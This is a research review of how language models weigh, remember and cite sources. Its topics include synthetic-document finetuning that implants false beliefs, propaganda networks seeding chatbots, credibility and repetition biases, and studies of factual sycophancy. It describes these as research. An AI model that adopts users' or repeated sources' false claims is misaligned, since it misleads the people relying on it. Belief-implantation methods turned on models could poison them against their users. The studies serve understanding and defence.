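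A fourth version, which replaced technical terms with everyday language, did lower belief on some tests, most clearly on one that presents the model with highly technical descriptions of the claim. But this rewrite changed the documents more than the others did and often made them generic, so it's hard to say whether the loss of authority caused the drop.

Other features of the documents mattered much more. In a companion experiment, the researchers started with documents that were vague, contradicted the intended story in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Belief in the story rose substantially when they made the documents consistent with it or stated it more directly. Making the documents look realistic helped much less.

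In the main training set-up, every synthetic document began with the same marker, and the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages without it. A model that tracked sources strictly could have learned to associate the false claim only with marked documents. The marker made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. But when asked about the subject without the marker in the prompt, the model still usually gave the false answer.

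### Why the results might differ

In the first experiment, the rest of the data supported some sources and not others. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, which conflicted mainly with what the model had learned in pre-training. Credibility may matter little when one side is so dominant.

Suppose that, in the weighting formula from the previous section, the model's earlier knowledge counts for as much as 1,000 synthetic documents. Training on 40,000 synthetic documents then gives the false claim 97.6% of the probability. Tripling the weight of each document because its source is credible raises this only to 99.2%. With 1,000 synthetic documents, the same tripling would raise the probability from 50% to 75%.

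The figure for earlier knowledge is invented, but 40,000 is the number of synthetic documents that Slocum and colleagues normally used. In their experiments, belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Credibility effects would be easier to detect in that range, while the belief is still forming.

The two experiments also made different comparisons. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' unreliable tag was wrong every time in the first stage. Slocum and colleagues compared respected names with unknown names or none, and did not include a source with a bad record, such as a website notorious for hoaxes. If models mainly learn to discount bad sources, an invented institute should do about as well as a famous university. The unseen tag's strong results fit this idea but are only weak evidence for it. Real names are also probably much weaker guides to accuracy than the tags were, since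 a university's name appears in jokes, complaints and misquotations as well as in sound research.

Explicit warnings are another way to mark a document as unreliable. In informal finetuning experiments from 2026, a bare statement that a document was false did little to stop the model from believing it. Attributing the document to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial, seemed to work better. But the experimenter tested only one claim, and later explained the difference largely by phrasing and by the model learning to disbelieve that claim, so the results are weak evidence that the named author or expert mattered.

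### Web addresses as source labels

Most pre-training documents come with the address of their web page, which developers usually discard. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. The model could use the domain name to predict the document's text, but it was not trained to predict the domain name itself.

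A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. With ordinary training, the average was 55.7% after the same number of tokens, and reaching 56.7% took 240 billion.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger saving using full web addresses. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. But the gain appeared only when each test prompt included five worked examples. With examples, the fully trained model averaged 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. Without them, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce Gao and colleagues' improvement, using different data and a different evaluation suite. Labelling each document with a quality score didn't help either.

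The quality scores may simply have been too coarse. After filtering, the dataset contained only three different values. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used the same scores in steps of a tenth and again matched 100 billion tokens of ordinary training with 60 billion. These are their final scores, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Label before each document | Average over nine tests, % |
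|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, fine | 47.3 |
| Quality score, coarse | 46.6 |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 |
| Five blank tokens | 47.1 |

Labels can make training more efficient without the model learning to trust certain sites and give their documents more weight. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%, and short descriptions of each document's topic gave 56.6%. The labels only had to show which pages belonged together, without identifying the site. This grouping helps with prediction for many reasons unrelated to truth, since pages from one site tend to share a subject, vocabulary and layout.

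The last part of a full address often summarizes the page, which also makes the next words easier to predict. The five blank tokens contained no information about any source, yet they produced 40% of the gain from full addresses. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that the model's attention to these tokens varied with document quality, which suggests that the model can pick up some signs of quality from the text alone.

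However, the random strings don't rule out learned trust, because the tags in the implicit meta-learning experiments were also random and the model still learned which to rely on. Gao and colleagues suggest that their model might learn to prioritise useful sources, or might just form a better-organised representation of the data without learning which groups are good. Their tests can't separate these possibilities because they measure general performance, not which of two contradictory sites the model believes. The quality scores don't settle the question either, because they rate how educational a page is, and an educational page can be wrong.

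Training with web addresses teaches a model what kind of text to expect from a site. On commonsense questions without worked examples, Gao and colleagues' model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. This partly resembles source tracking, since the answers depend on the source in the prompt. But to get these results, the model needs only a rough idea of how people write on each site, not knowledge of what anyone on 4chan said about a particular question.

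### Naming the document behind an answer

A stricter test of source memory is to ask the model where a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, trained a model to answer a question and then cite a document from its training data. They created 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, and put each fact in only one document. Every document had an identifier made from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

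The researchers continued pre-training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents with their identifiers. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach it to cite. The main test used the other half, whose identifiers the model had seen but never practised citing.

With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly. Its top citation was right for 47.3% of the correct answers, so it gave both the right answer and the right source about 42% of the time. It could cite only identifiers from its training data, but with 100,000 documents, a random guess would almost never be right. The surnames could have served as clues, so the researchers also tried random eight-digit identifiers. The citation score fell only to 39.8%, so most of the ability did not depend on the names.

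The model was much better at recalling facts than at recalling where it had read them. Citation also depended on how the researchers presented the documents. Placing a document's identifier only once, at the start or end, worked poorly, apparently because the model linked it to the whole document rather than to individual facts. But a single identifier at the end was enough if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

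The researchers also had to show the model each document several times, with its sentences in different orders. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

### From invented biographies to real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the same task on Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with fictional documents written after the model's original training, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title after each passage helped very little. On questions about scientific papers, Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 65.7% for its answers, but only 2.4% of its citations named the right paper. Repeating the title after each fact, which had worked on the invented biographies, gave 2.5% correct citations.

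GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025 that had none of this training, scored 93.0% for its answers to the same questions and 0.0% for its citations. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers could restrict Qwen's citations to real titles from the corpus but could not do this for GPT-4.1. Even so, a model can evidently know a lot about a subject without being able to name the papers that contain the answers.

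Wikipedia articles were easier to cite correctly. Qwen reached 20.0% citation precision on them before it had trained on any labelled documents, partly because an article's title is usually the name of the thing the question is about. A correct Wikipedia citation may therefore be a guess based on the question.

Huang and colleagues tried to improve citations by generating practice material from the corpus, a method they call active indexing. Some practice questions were about the contents of a named document. Others required the model to combine several documents and cite each one. Citation precision on the scientific papers rose from 2.4% to 32.6%, while the answer score barely changed, from 65.7% to 66.6%. The practice material was about seven times as long as the original corpus.

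A further test on the fictional documents shows what the practice changed. The researchers gave the models different amounts of information and recorded how often they named the right document first:

| Training method | Whole document, % | Part of document, % | Question and correct answer, % | Question and model's own answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title added to passages | 27.0 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
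| Same, with more repetition | 74.6 | 10.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Active indexing | 95.2 | 72.8 | 66.4 | 54.2 |

Repetition taught the model which title follows which document, but this was almost no help in naming the source of a single fact. Active indexing closed much of the gap between the two tasks. Guessing from the titles can't explain all of the improvement. When the researchers ranked the 6,822 titles by similarity to a question and its answer, the correct title ranked 208th on average. Even on questions where similarity was a poor guide, about 40% of the model's citations were correct.

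These results don't replace Khalifa and colleagues' 47.3%, because Huang and colleagues generated practice material for every document in the corpus. Their model therefore answered new questions about documents it had already practised citing. Khalifa and colleagues tested documents that the model had never practised citing, but those documents were short, uniform and artificial. The low scores for added titles are probably the better guide to how well a model would cite real documents without such practice.

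A model can also cite the correct source without remembering where it learned the fact. It may have learned the fact in its original pre-training and only later associated it with a title. This is much less of a concern for the fictional documents, since the model couldn't have read them earlier.

Neither study deliberately used documents that contradict each other. In the town example, a model would have to link 1820 to source A and 1850 to source B, and retain both links. The practice questions about a named document's contents are closest to the prompt "According to B, the town's founding year was". Researchers could turn them into a direct test by giving two documents conflicting dates and asking for each document's date in turn.

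## When sources in the prompt disagree, whose claim wins?

A prompt can contain two documents that give conflicting dates, each labeled with its source. The model can then read who said what instead of having to remember it. If the user asks only for the date, the model has to weigh one claim against the other, and we can check whether it does so sensibly.

### How much each source should count

Suppose the town was founded in either 1820 or 1850, and we start with no reason to favour either year. The civil registry, which is right 90% of the time, gives 1820. That makes the odds 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, in favour of 1820. Two residents, who are each right 60% of the time, give 1850. Either resident's answer alone would make the odds 1.5 to 1 in favour of 1850. If they reached their answers independently, we multiply their odds to get 2.25 to 1. Dividing 9 by 2.25 leaves odds of 4 to 1 in favour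 of 1820, a probability of 80%, so the registry's claim should still win.

In general, if the sources in group $A$ give 1820, those in group $B$ give 1850, and source $i$ is right with probability $r_i$, then

$$\text{odds of 1820}=\text{prior odds}\times\prod_{i\in A}\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}\times\prod_{j\in B}\frac{1-r_j}{r_j}$$

Enough weak sources can outweigh a strong one. Six independent residents would outweigh the registry, since 1.5 to the sixth power is about 11.4. But if the second resident copied the first, or the prompt repeats the first resident's statement, the odds in favor of 1850 stay at 1.5 to 1.

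We rarely know how reliable real sources are, so it's hard to say that a model gives one too much weight. Repeating a source's text is a cleaner test, because the copies should add no weight however reliable the source is. Copies also help distinguish source tracking from pooling, since a model that pools the text in its prompt will count every copy.

### Institutions against individuals

Early work on conflicting documents paid little attention to who wrote them. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models of that time on web pages that disagreed about contested questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question, and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

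*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) isolated the effect of the source. The researchers changed one detail at a time in descriptions of 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, creating 7,440 conflicting pairs. Because the entities were invented, the models couldn't rely on facts learned in training. The descriptions were plain tables, so a preference for formal prose couldn't affect the answer. The researchers attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user (such as @GrantedMortal7505), and asked 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters to choose between the two values.

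A model might favour one value for reasons unrelated to the source, so the researchers measured how much its answer changed when they added the labels:

$$SP=P(\text{A}\mid\text{tables with sources})-P(\text{A}\mid\text{tables without sources})$$

If a model gives value A a 55% chance without source labels and a 70% chance when A comes from a newspaper and B from a private person, its source preference is 15 percentage points in the newspaper's favour. The researchers averaged this difference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders.

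Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. Every model also ranked the four types of source consistently. For example, any model that favoured governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals also favoured governments over individuals. The combined ranking put governments first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both governments and newspapers over both kinds of individual. Within each type, all the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

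With two equally plausible values and no sources, the right response is to say that the question can't be answered. When the researchers offered this as a third option, most models rarely took it:

| Model | Probability of "can't be answered" without sources, % | With sources, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.8 | 40.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.0 | 9.5 |
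| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-27B abstained less once the labels appeared, as one would expect, since sources of different types give some reason to choose. However, the 14B and 72B Qwen models abstained more. When the models did choose, 11 of the 13 ranked the sources in the same order as before.

A model's answers about which sources it finds credible only imperfectly predict how it will use them. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which sources they found more credible, testing 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139 of them, the model stated a preference in the same direction as the one it had shown when resolving conflicts, but significantly stronger. In 38, a significant preference reversed.

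### Names with reputations

Real sources have reputations that a model could have learned in training. In the previous section, crediting training documents to famous institutions barely affected what a model learned from their content. Source names have much more effect in a prompt, where the model can read them as it answers.

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories or research papers that had the same meaning but different source names, and asked, for example, which story met higher journalistic standards or which paper was better. Larger models such as GPT-4.1-Mini showed strong preferences between sources, and the models with strong preferences mostly agreed with each other. The smallest Llama and Qwen models hardly distinguished between sources.

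The models' preferences depended on the subject, as they should. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers about health and medicine, but only 19% for computer vision. They handled other signs of credibility less well. Some models favoured news outlets with fewer followers, and models often treated an outlet's age differently when the prompt gave its founding date instead of its age in years. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. A model that tracked the source rather than its name would have treated the two alike.

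Khan and colleagues also used real articles about 3,855 news events, with one article per event from each of a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names between articles, the models' choices shifted with the names, and articles with a right-leaning perspective did better under a left-leaning or centrist name. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

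It isn't clear where these rankings come from. The researchers counted how often each outlet's name appears with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten public training corpora. Fox News had high counts but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. A simple frequency effect like the one found in training therefore doesn't explain the rankings, although this phrase is a narrow measure of reputation. The models also had to pick the better article, not decide which of two factual claims is true, so the experiment is better evidence of what they select than of what they believe.

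### The same post twice

To compare credibility with numbers, Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three ways. In one test, two users made the same claim in separate tables. In another, the two users shared one table, with both names in its header. In the third, the prompt contained one user's table twice. The shifts below are changes in source preference compared with a prompt that has one user and one table, averaged over the 13 models:

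| Evidence against the government's claim | Extra sources | Extra copies of the table | Average shift, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, separate tables | 1 | 1 | 33.9 |
| Two users, one shared table | 1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| One user, table shown twice | 0 | 1 | 30.0 |

When the two users appeared in separate tables, every model switched to their claim. This could be reasonable, because if the government is right 65% of the time and each user 60% of the time, two independent users who agree are stronger evidence (odds of 2.25 to 1) than the government (1.86 to 1). But the models should then prefer the users' claim just as strongly when both users share a table, and in that test they stayed with the government.

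When one user repeats a table, the copy adds no new evidence, so favouring the repeated claim is harder to justify, yet every model did. An extra copy of the table added about 30 points, while an extra user added roughly 4 to 6. By this measure, the models responded mostly to the amount of text and only slightly to the number of sources. The shared table may have had a small effect partly because the models failed to notice the second name in the header, but that wouldn't explain the large effect of a plain copy.

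Models usually preferred a claim without a source to one with a named source if the unsourced claim was repeated, again reversing their original preference. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither claim had a source, so the credibility of the named source still had some influence. People show a similar bias, known as the illusory truth effect, in which hearing a statement again makes it seem more accurate.

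The researchers tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking. They had more success finetuning Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher, $f_t$, and trained a student, $f_s$, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one of them, $R$, repeated a table and the other, $U$, did not. The student minimised

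$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,D\left(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(U)\right)+0.8\,D\left(f_t(U)\,\|\,f_s(R)\right)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The term weighted 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The term weighted 0.8 trains the student to answer the repetitive prompt as the teacher answered the version without repetition.

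The training used newspapers and private persons as sources, and the test used governments and social media users. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government contradicted a social media user. When a government contradicted an unattributed claim, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, but the model's ordinary preference for the government also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The training and instruction make a model apply its existing preferences more consistently, but they don't make those preferences more accurate.

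The models in these tests had to answer without reasoning first, and they are older and smaller than the leading systems of late 2026, which may handle repetition better. The two tables in the prompt were also exact copies, so a developer could remove one. Repetition is much harder to filter out on the web, where many sites can publish the same claim in different words.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested 10 chatbots on 15 false narratives the network had promoted between April 2022 and February 2025. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (2025), a summary of NewsGuard's audit by the Ukrainian news outlet Militarnyi, reports that the chatbots repeated the false narratives in 33% of cases.

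If a chatbot treats 150 sites as 150 independent sources, it is making the same error as Schuster and colleagues' models on a larger scale. But the audit can't show that repetition caused the false answers. There may have been few reliable pages about some of the claims, so even a chatbot that treated the network as one source might have found nothing that contradicted it. The claims could also have been in the chatbots' training data, not just in their search results.

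Later results are mixed, and they cover more than the Pravda network. In a January 2026 audit that used only 10 claims, 11 chatbots repeated false claims about topics in the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an August test in which the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it.

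*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test with questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The change since 2025 is encouraging, but the questions and chatbots also changed, so the results don't show how much any particular system improved.

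### The user as one more source

Users are sources too, and models often adopt their mistaken beliefs. Researchers call this sycophancy and usually attribute it to training models to win human approval. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that sycophancy about facts is largely an instance of models' general tendency to revise their answers in light of claims in the prompt, and that models give the user's unsupported claim too much weight.

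The researchers tested two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on difficult multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong answer that another model had found most plausible. The sentence came from the user ("I believe the answer is"), a friend, an expert, a textbook, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool.

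Credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did, though the user had more influence than an unnamed friend. The lookup tool was especially influential, but most models changed their answers nearly as much when the user merely reported what the tool had returned. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers in the same prompt, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

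The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate, at 20%, 50% or 90%. This is the pattern the odds calculation calls for, though with more than two options the numbers change. On a question with ten options, suppose a source's mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong answers. The factor by which its choice should gain on any one rival is then

$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/9}$$

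This equals 2.25 for a source that is right 20% of the time, 9 at 50%, and 81 at 90%. A source that is right 20% of the time is evidence against its own answer on a two-option question, but mild evidence for it when there are ten options. A model that starts at 50 to 1 in favour of its own answer should give it up when a 90% accurate source disagrees, even if the source happens to be wrong. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the support available when the model made it, not by whether the new answer was correct.

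If sycophancy were an attempt to please the user, it should weaken when the user can't see the answer. The researchers told the models that their answer would go either to the user or to a private grader, and that only factual correctness would count. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers also checked that the models understood who would see the response, using a separate task in which one choice earned points only if the user received it. The similar effect in both cases counts against the idea that models flatter users strategically. Training for approval could still have caused the behaviour, because a habit learned that way could persist whoever reads the answer.

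### Stubborn models

A model that rarely adopts users' suggestions may rarely change its answers, whoever makes the suggestion. To check this, Shapira and colleagues added questions that the models had initially got wrong, and had the user or a credible source endorse the right answer, so that half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. Opus 5 adopted 21% of the suggestions when they came from the user and 27% when the same suggestions came from a credible source. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

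Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected many corrections that it had good reason to accept. It distinguished less between the two kinds of source: a credible source raised the odds that Opus 5 would adopt a suggestion by a factor of about 1.4, compared with about 14 for Sonnet 5. These factors are averages over many questions, so they are only a rough guide to how either model treats a single claim. Neither model does well by the standard at the start of this section, because Opus 5 gives too little weight to credible sources and Sonnet 5 gives too much to users.

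The same trade-off appeared within individual models when the researchers tried to reduce sycophancy, which suggests that it doesn't only reflect differences in how confident each model is in its initial answers. The researchers used system prompts that warned against deferring to the user and, in two open-weight models, a method that adjusts the activations. These measures also made the models less likely to follow credible sources. The reductions in sycophancy and in following credible sources were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones.

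### Removing a thousand weights

Even if sycophancy and responsiveness to credible sources rise and fall together, they may not have the same cause inside the model. To look for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues removed the weights that contributed most to sycophancy, then tested whether the models also became less responsive to credible sources.

They collected 512 examples for each model in which it had given in to a user, either by adopting the user's wrong answer or by abandoning a right answer that the user doubted. For every weight $w$, they estimated how much harder the sycophantic response would be to produce without it:

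$$\text{score}(w)=-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log probability of that response, averaged over the examples. A high score means setting the weight to zero should make the response less likely. The model has billions of weights. The researchers protected the ones that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

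The change reduced how often Llama gave in from 57.4% to 37.5% on new questions with the same kinds of user pressure. When the user pushed back after the model had answered, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect. No score on the tests of general ability fell by four points or more, so the method hadn't simply damaged the models.

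The examples used to choose the weights contained no experts, textbooks or tools, yet the change also made the models less responsive to such sources. The table gives the average shift towards a suggested answer, measured in log-odds, with higher numbers meaning more influence:

| Model and suggestion | User, before | User, after | Credible source, before | Credible source, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
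| Llama, correct suggestion | 5.91 | 2.95 | 6.14 | 2.86 |
| Llama, wrong suggestion | 5.59 | 3.63 | 6.49 | 3.88 |
| Qwen, correct suggestion | 19.06 | 13.29 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Qwen, wrong suggestion | 16.37 | 9.42 | 24.97 | 15.91 |

The intervention reduced a credible source's influence on Llama by 53% when the source's suggestion was correct and by 40% when it was wrong, so it reduced useful updating more than harmful updating. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% for correct suggestions and 36% for wrong ones.

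The researchers then chose a new set of 1,000 weights using only examples with credible sources. Of these weights, 30.2% in Qwen and 38.8% in Llama were also in the sycophancy set. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 69.9% and 84.7%, which is about the highest overlap one could expect. Weights selected for recalling facts, without any claim in the prompt, overlapped with the sycophancy set by only about 1%.

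This is good evidence that the two behaviours share some machinery in these models, but the overlap is far from complete. The machinery that isn't shared might be specific to users, which would leave room to reduce sycophancy without making a model ignore good evidence. The researchers could not inspect the frontier models' weights, so they could not check whether those models work the same way. Removing the weights also had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or on the models' tendency to validate users' moral views, so the account does not cover every behaviour that people call sycophancy.

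### Memory, user and document together

In many conversations, a model can draw on its own knowledge, the user's opinion and a retrieved document. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested all three together in 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, using multiple-choice questions about common sense and mathematics. Each prompt had 13 versions, because the user and the document could each be right, wrong or absent, and either could come first when both were present.

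The researchers estimated how much each source changed the odds of a right answer. For GPT-4o-mini on the common-sense questions, a correct document multiplied the odds by about 18 compared with no document, and a correct user multiplied them by about 12. The odds were about 34 times higher on questions the model could answer unaided than on those it couldn't. The ratio of the user's effect to the document's is 0.66, and any ratio below 1 means the document had more influence.

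Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The difference was usually modest, with an average ratio of user influence to document influence of about 0.9. Although people often blame post-training for sycophancy, it lowered the average ratio from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the Qwen3 models. Post-training can still favour users over the model's own statements. Pan, Fan and colleagues found in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* that instruction-tuned open-weight models leaned significantly towards what the user had said earlier in a conversation over what the model itself had said.

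The preference for documents was also fragile, and it nearly disappeared with more natural wording. In the simplest prompts, the user and the document just stated an answer. When Li, Chu and colleagues replaced these statements with claims written to fit the question, the average ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 on common sense and from 0.84 to 0.99 on mathematics.

Most of the models accepted external claims too readily. When a model's own answer was wrong, it adopted a correct one from the user or document 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the questions. When its own answer was right and the external claim was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Instructing Qwen3-8B to rely only on its own knowledge raised how often it kept a right answer from 45% to 57%, without making it less likely to adopt correct claims.

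Finetuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on all 13 versions of the prompts, which included correct, incorrect and conflicting claims. Its accuracy rose from 10.7% to 51.7% when every external claim was wrong, and from 59.9% to 73.7% when the user and document disagreed. But when its own answer was wrong, it accepted a correct claim only 65% of the time, down from 92%. The prompts didn't indicate which users or documents were reliable, so the model could learn when to use its own knowledge but not which source to rely on.

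## Can a model report who said what without taking sides?

Most of the tests in the previous section required the right answer, so the models had to choose between sources. A user may instead want to know that the registry gives 1820 and a resident gives 1850, and judge for herself. To help her, a model has to keep track of which party made each claim, state each party's view correctly even when the model treats that view as false, and report the disagreement without resolving it.

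A model that fails at one of these may have lost track of who said what. Or it may still have that information but answer out of habit, for example by correcting the resident's date when the user only asked what the resident said. An instruction might fix the second kind of failure but not the first, because it can't restore missing information.

### Whose word was it?

Psychologists use the term source monitoring for working out where a memory came from. In Johnson and Raye's framework, people infer a memory's origin from its qualities. Memories of things they saw or heard tend to have more sensory detail, while memories of things they imagined tend to have more traces of the thinking that produced them. Reality monitoring is the part of source monitoring that separates perceived from imagined things. In tests with word pairs, people often mistake words they imagined for words they saw.

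A chatbot can make a similar mistake in a long conversation by treating its own earlier guess as something the user said. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted the word-pair test for six open-weight models: four variants of Gemma 3, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and a version of Llama 4. In some trials, the model copied the second word of a complete pair, and in others it received only the first word and supplied the second. The model then had to say whether the second word came from outside or from itself.

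When asked immediately, every model recognised its own words 100% of the time, but accuracy on words from outside ranged from 48% to 100%. Many errors began with a copying mistake, in which the model wrote a different word and then called it its own, which is arguably correct. When the models copied the word correctly, they usually identified its source correctly.

The pattern reversed when the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about them. They then averaged 66% accuracy on words from outside and 48% on their own words. Without feedback on their answers, the gap was wider, at 76% and 38%.

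One might conclude that the models remember other people's words better than their own. But a model that can't tell the difference and answers "outside" 70% of the time will score 70% on outside words and 30% on its own. To separate real discrimination from a preference for one answer, Ranjan and colleagues used a standard measure from psychology:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of the model's own words that it labels as its own, and $F$ is the share of outside words that it labels as its own. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In the example, both shares are 0.3, so $d'$ is zero.

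Without feedback, most models scored close to zero, so they showed almost no ability to tell the sources apart. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a $d'$ of 2.0 in the shorter conversations and 1.6 in the longer ones. A $d'$ of 2.0 corresponds to 84% correct answers for a model with no preference for either answer. With feedback, the smallest Gemma model scored −0.95 in the shorter conversations, so it distinguished the sources but gave its answers the wrong way round. Reversing every answer would have made about two thirds of them right.

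The word pairs were in the same conversation as the questions, so the models didn't have to remember them as a person would. The models had written the second word of each pair themselves, by either copying or inventing it, so they had to check whether the word had first appeared in the user's turn. The researchers left the maximum context length at the software's default. If some of the longer conversations exceeded it, the models couldn't have seen the earliest pairs and could only have guessed.

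The experiment also had only two sources, the model and its user. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) deals with conversations among several people, in which general-purpose memory systems misattribute statements. It proposes storing people's statements word for word, each with a link to its source, alongside summaries of each person and of the group. But this assumes that the system knows who is speaking, which can be hard to tell when people use several names.

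### Read or remembered?

A model can also have two sources for the same text. If a retrieved document was in its training data, the model might take an answer from the prompt or from parametric knowledge, and the wording could be identical. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, borrowed the idea of reality monitoring and looked for a difference in the activations. They ran each model with and without a passage in the prompt, and measured how far the activations moved at each layer:

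$$\text{shift}_\ell=\left\langle h_\ell^{\text{with}}-h_\ell^{\text{without}},\,v_\ell\right\rangle$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the last token's activation at layer $\ell$, and $v_\ell$ is the direction along which these differences vary most. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the shifts whether the passage was in the training data.

Given one passage of each kind, the classifier would rank the familiar one higher 71% to 95% of the time, depending on which of nine models it was applied to. Methods based only on the probability the model assigns to the passage did so 55% to 60% of the time. The signal remained when the researchers matched the passages by topic, and it also appeared when the models summarised text or answered questions.

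Yu and colleagues stress that this doesn't reveal where any particular answer came from, because a model can still take its answer from the text of a familiar document instead of from memory. The labels may also be wrong. The "familiar" passages came from Wikipedia before late March 2017 and the "unfamiliar" ones from after the start of February 2018, but the models date from 2024 and could have trained on both. The classifier may therefore have picked up something about the age of the passages. On another set of Wikipedia passages, its performance fell to chance, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the way that dataset was split. For now, there is no dependable way to tell whether a model read or remembered something, even with access to its activations.

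### Beliefs the model treats as false

If the user asks what the resident believes, the model should report 1850, even if its own answer is 1820. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests a minimal version of this ability with a benchmark called KaBLE, which combines 1,000 statements, half true and half false, with 13 kinds of question. The simplest ask whether a statement is true. Others present the statement as somebody's belief, then ask either about the world ("I believe that X. Is it true that X?") or about the person ("I believe that X. Do I believe that X?"). The right answer to the question about the person is yes, even if X is absurd.

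The 15 models in this version of the study confirmed that a user held a false belief only 54.4% of the time, compared with about 81% when a third person held it. In a task where James believes a claim and Mary does not, the figure was about 92%. Most models managed this task, which is the closest to the example of the town's two founding dates because the model has to keep two people's opposing views apart.

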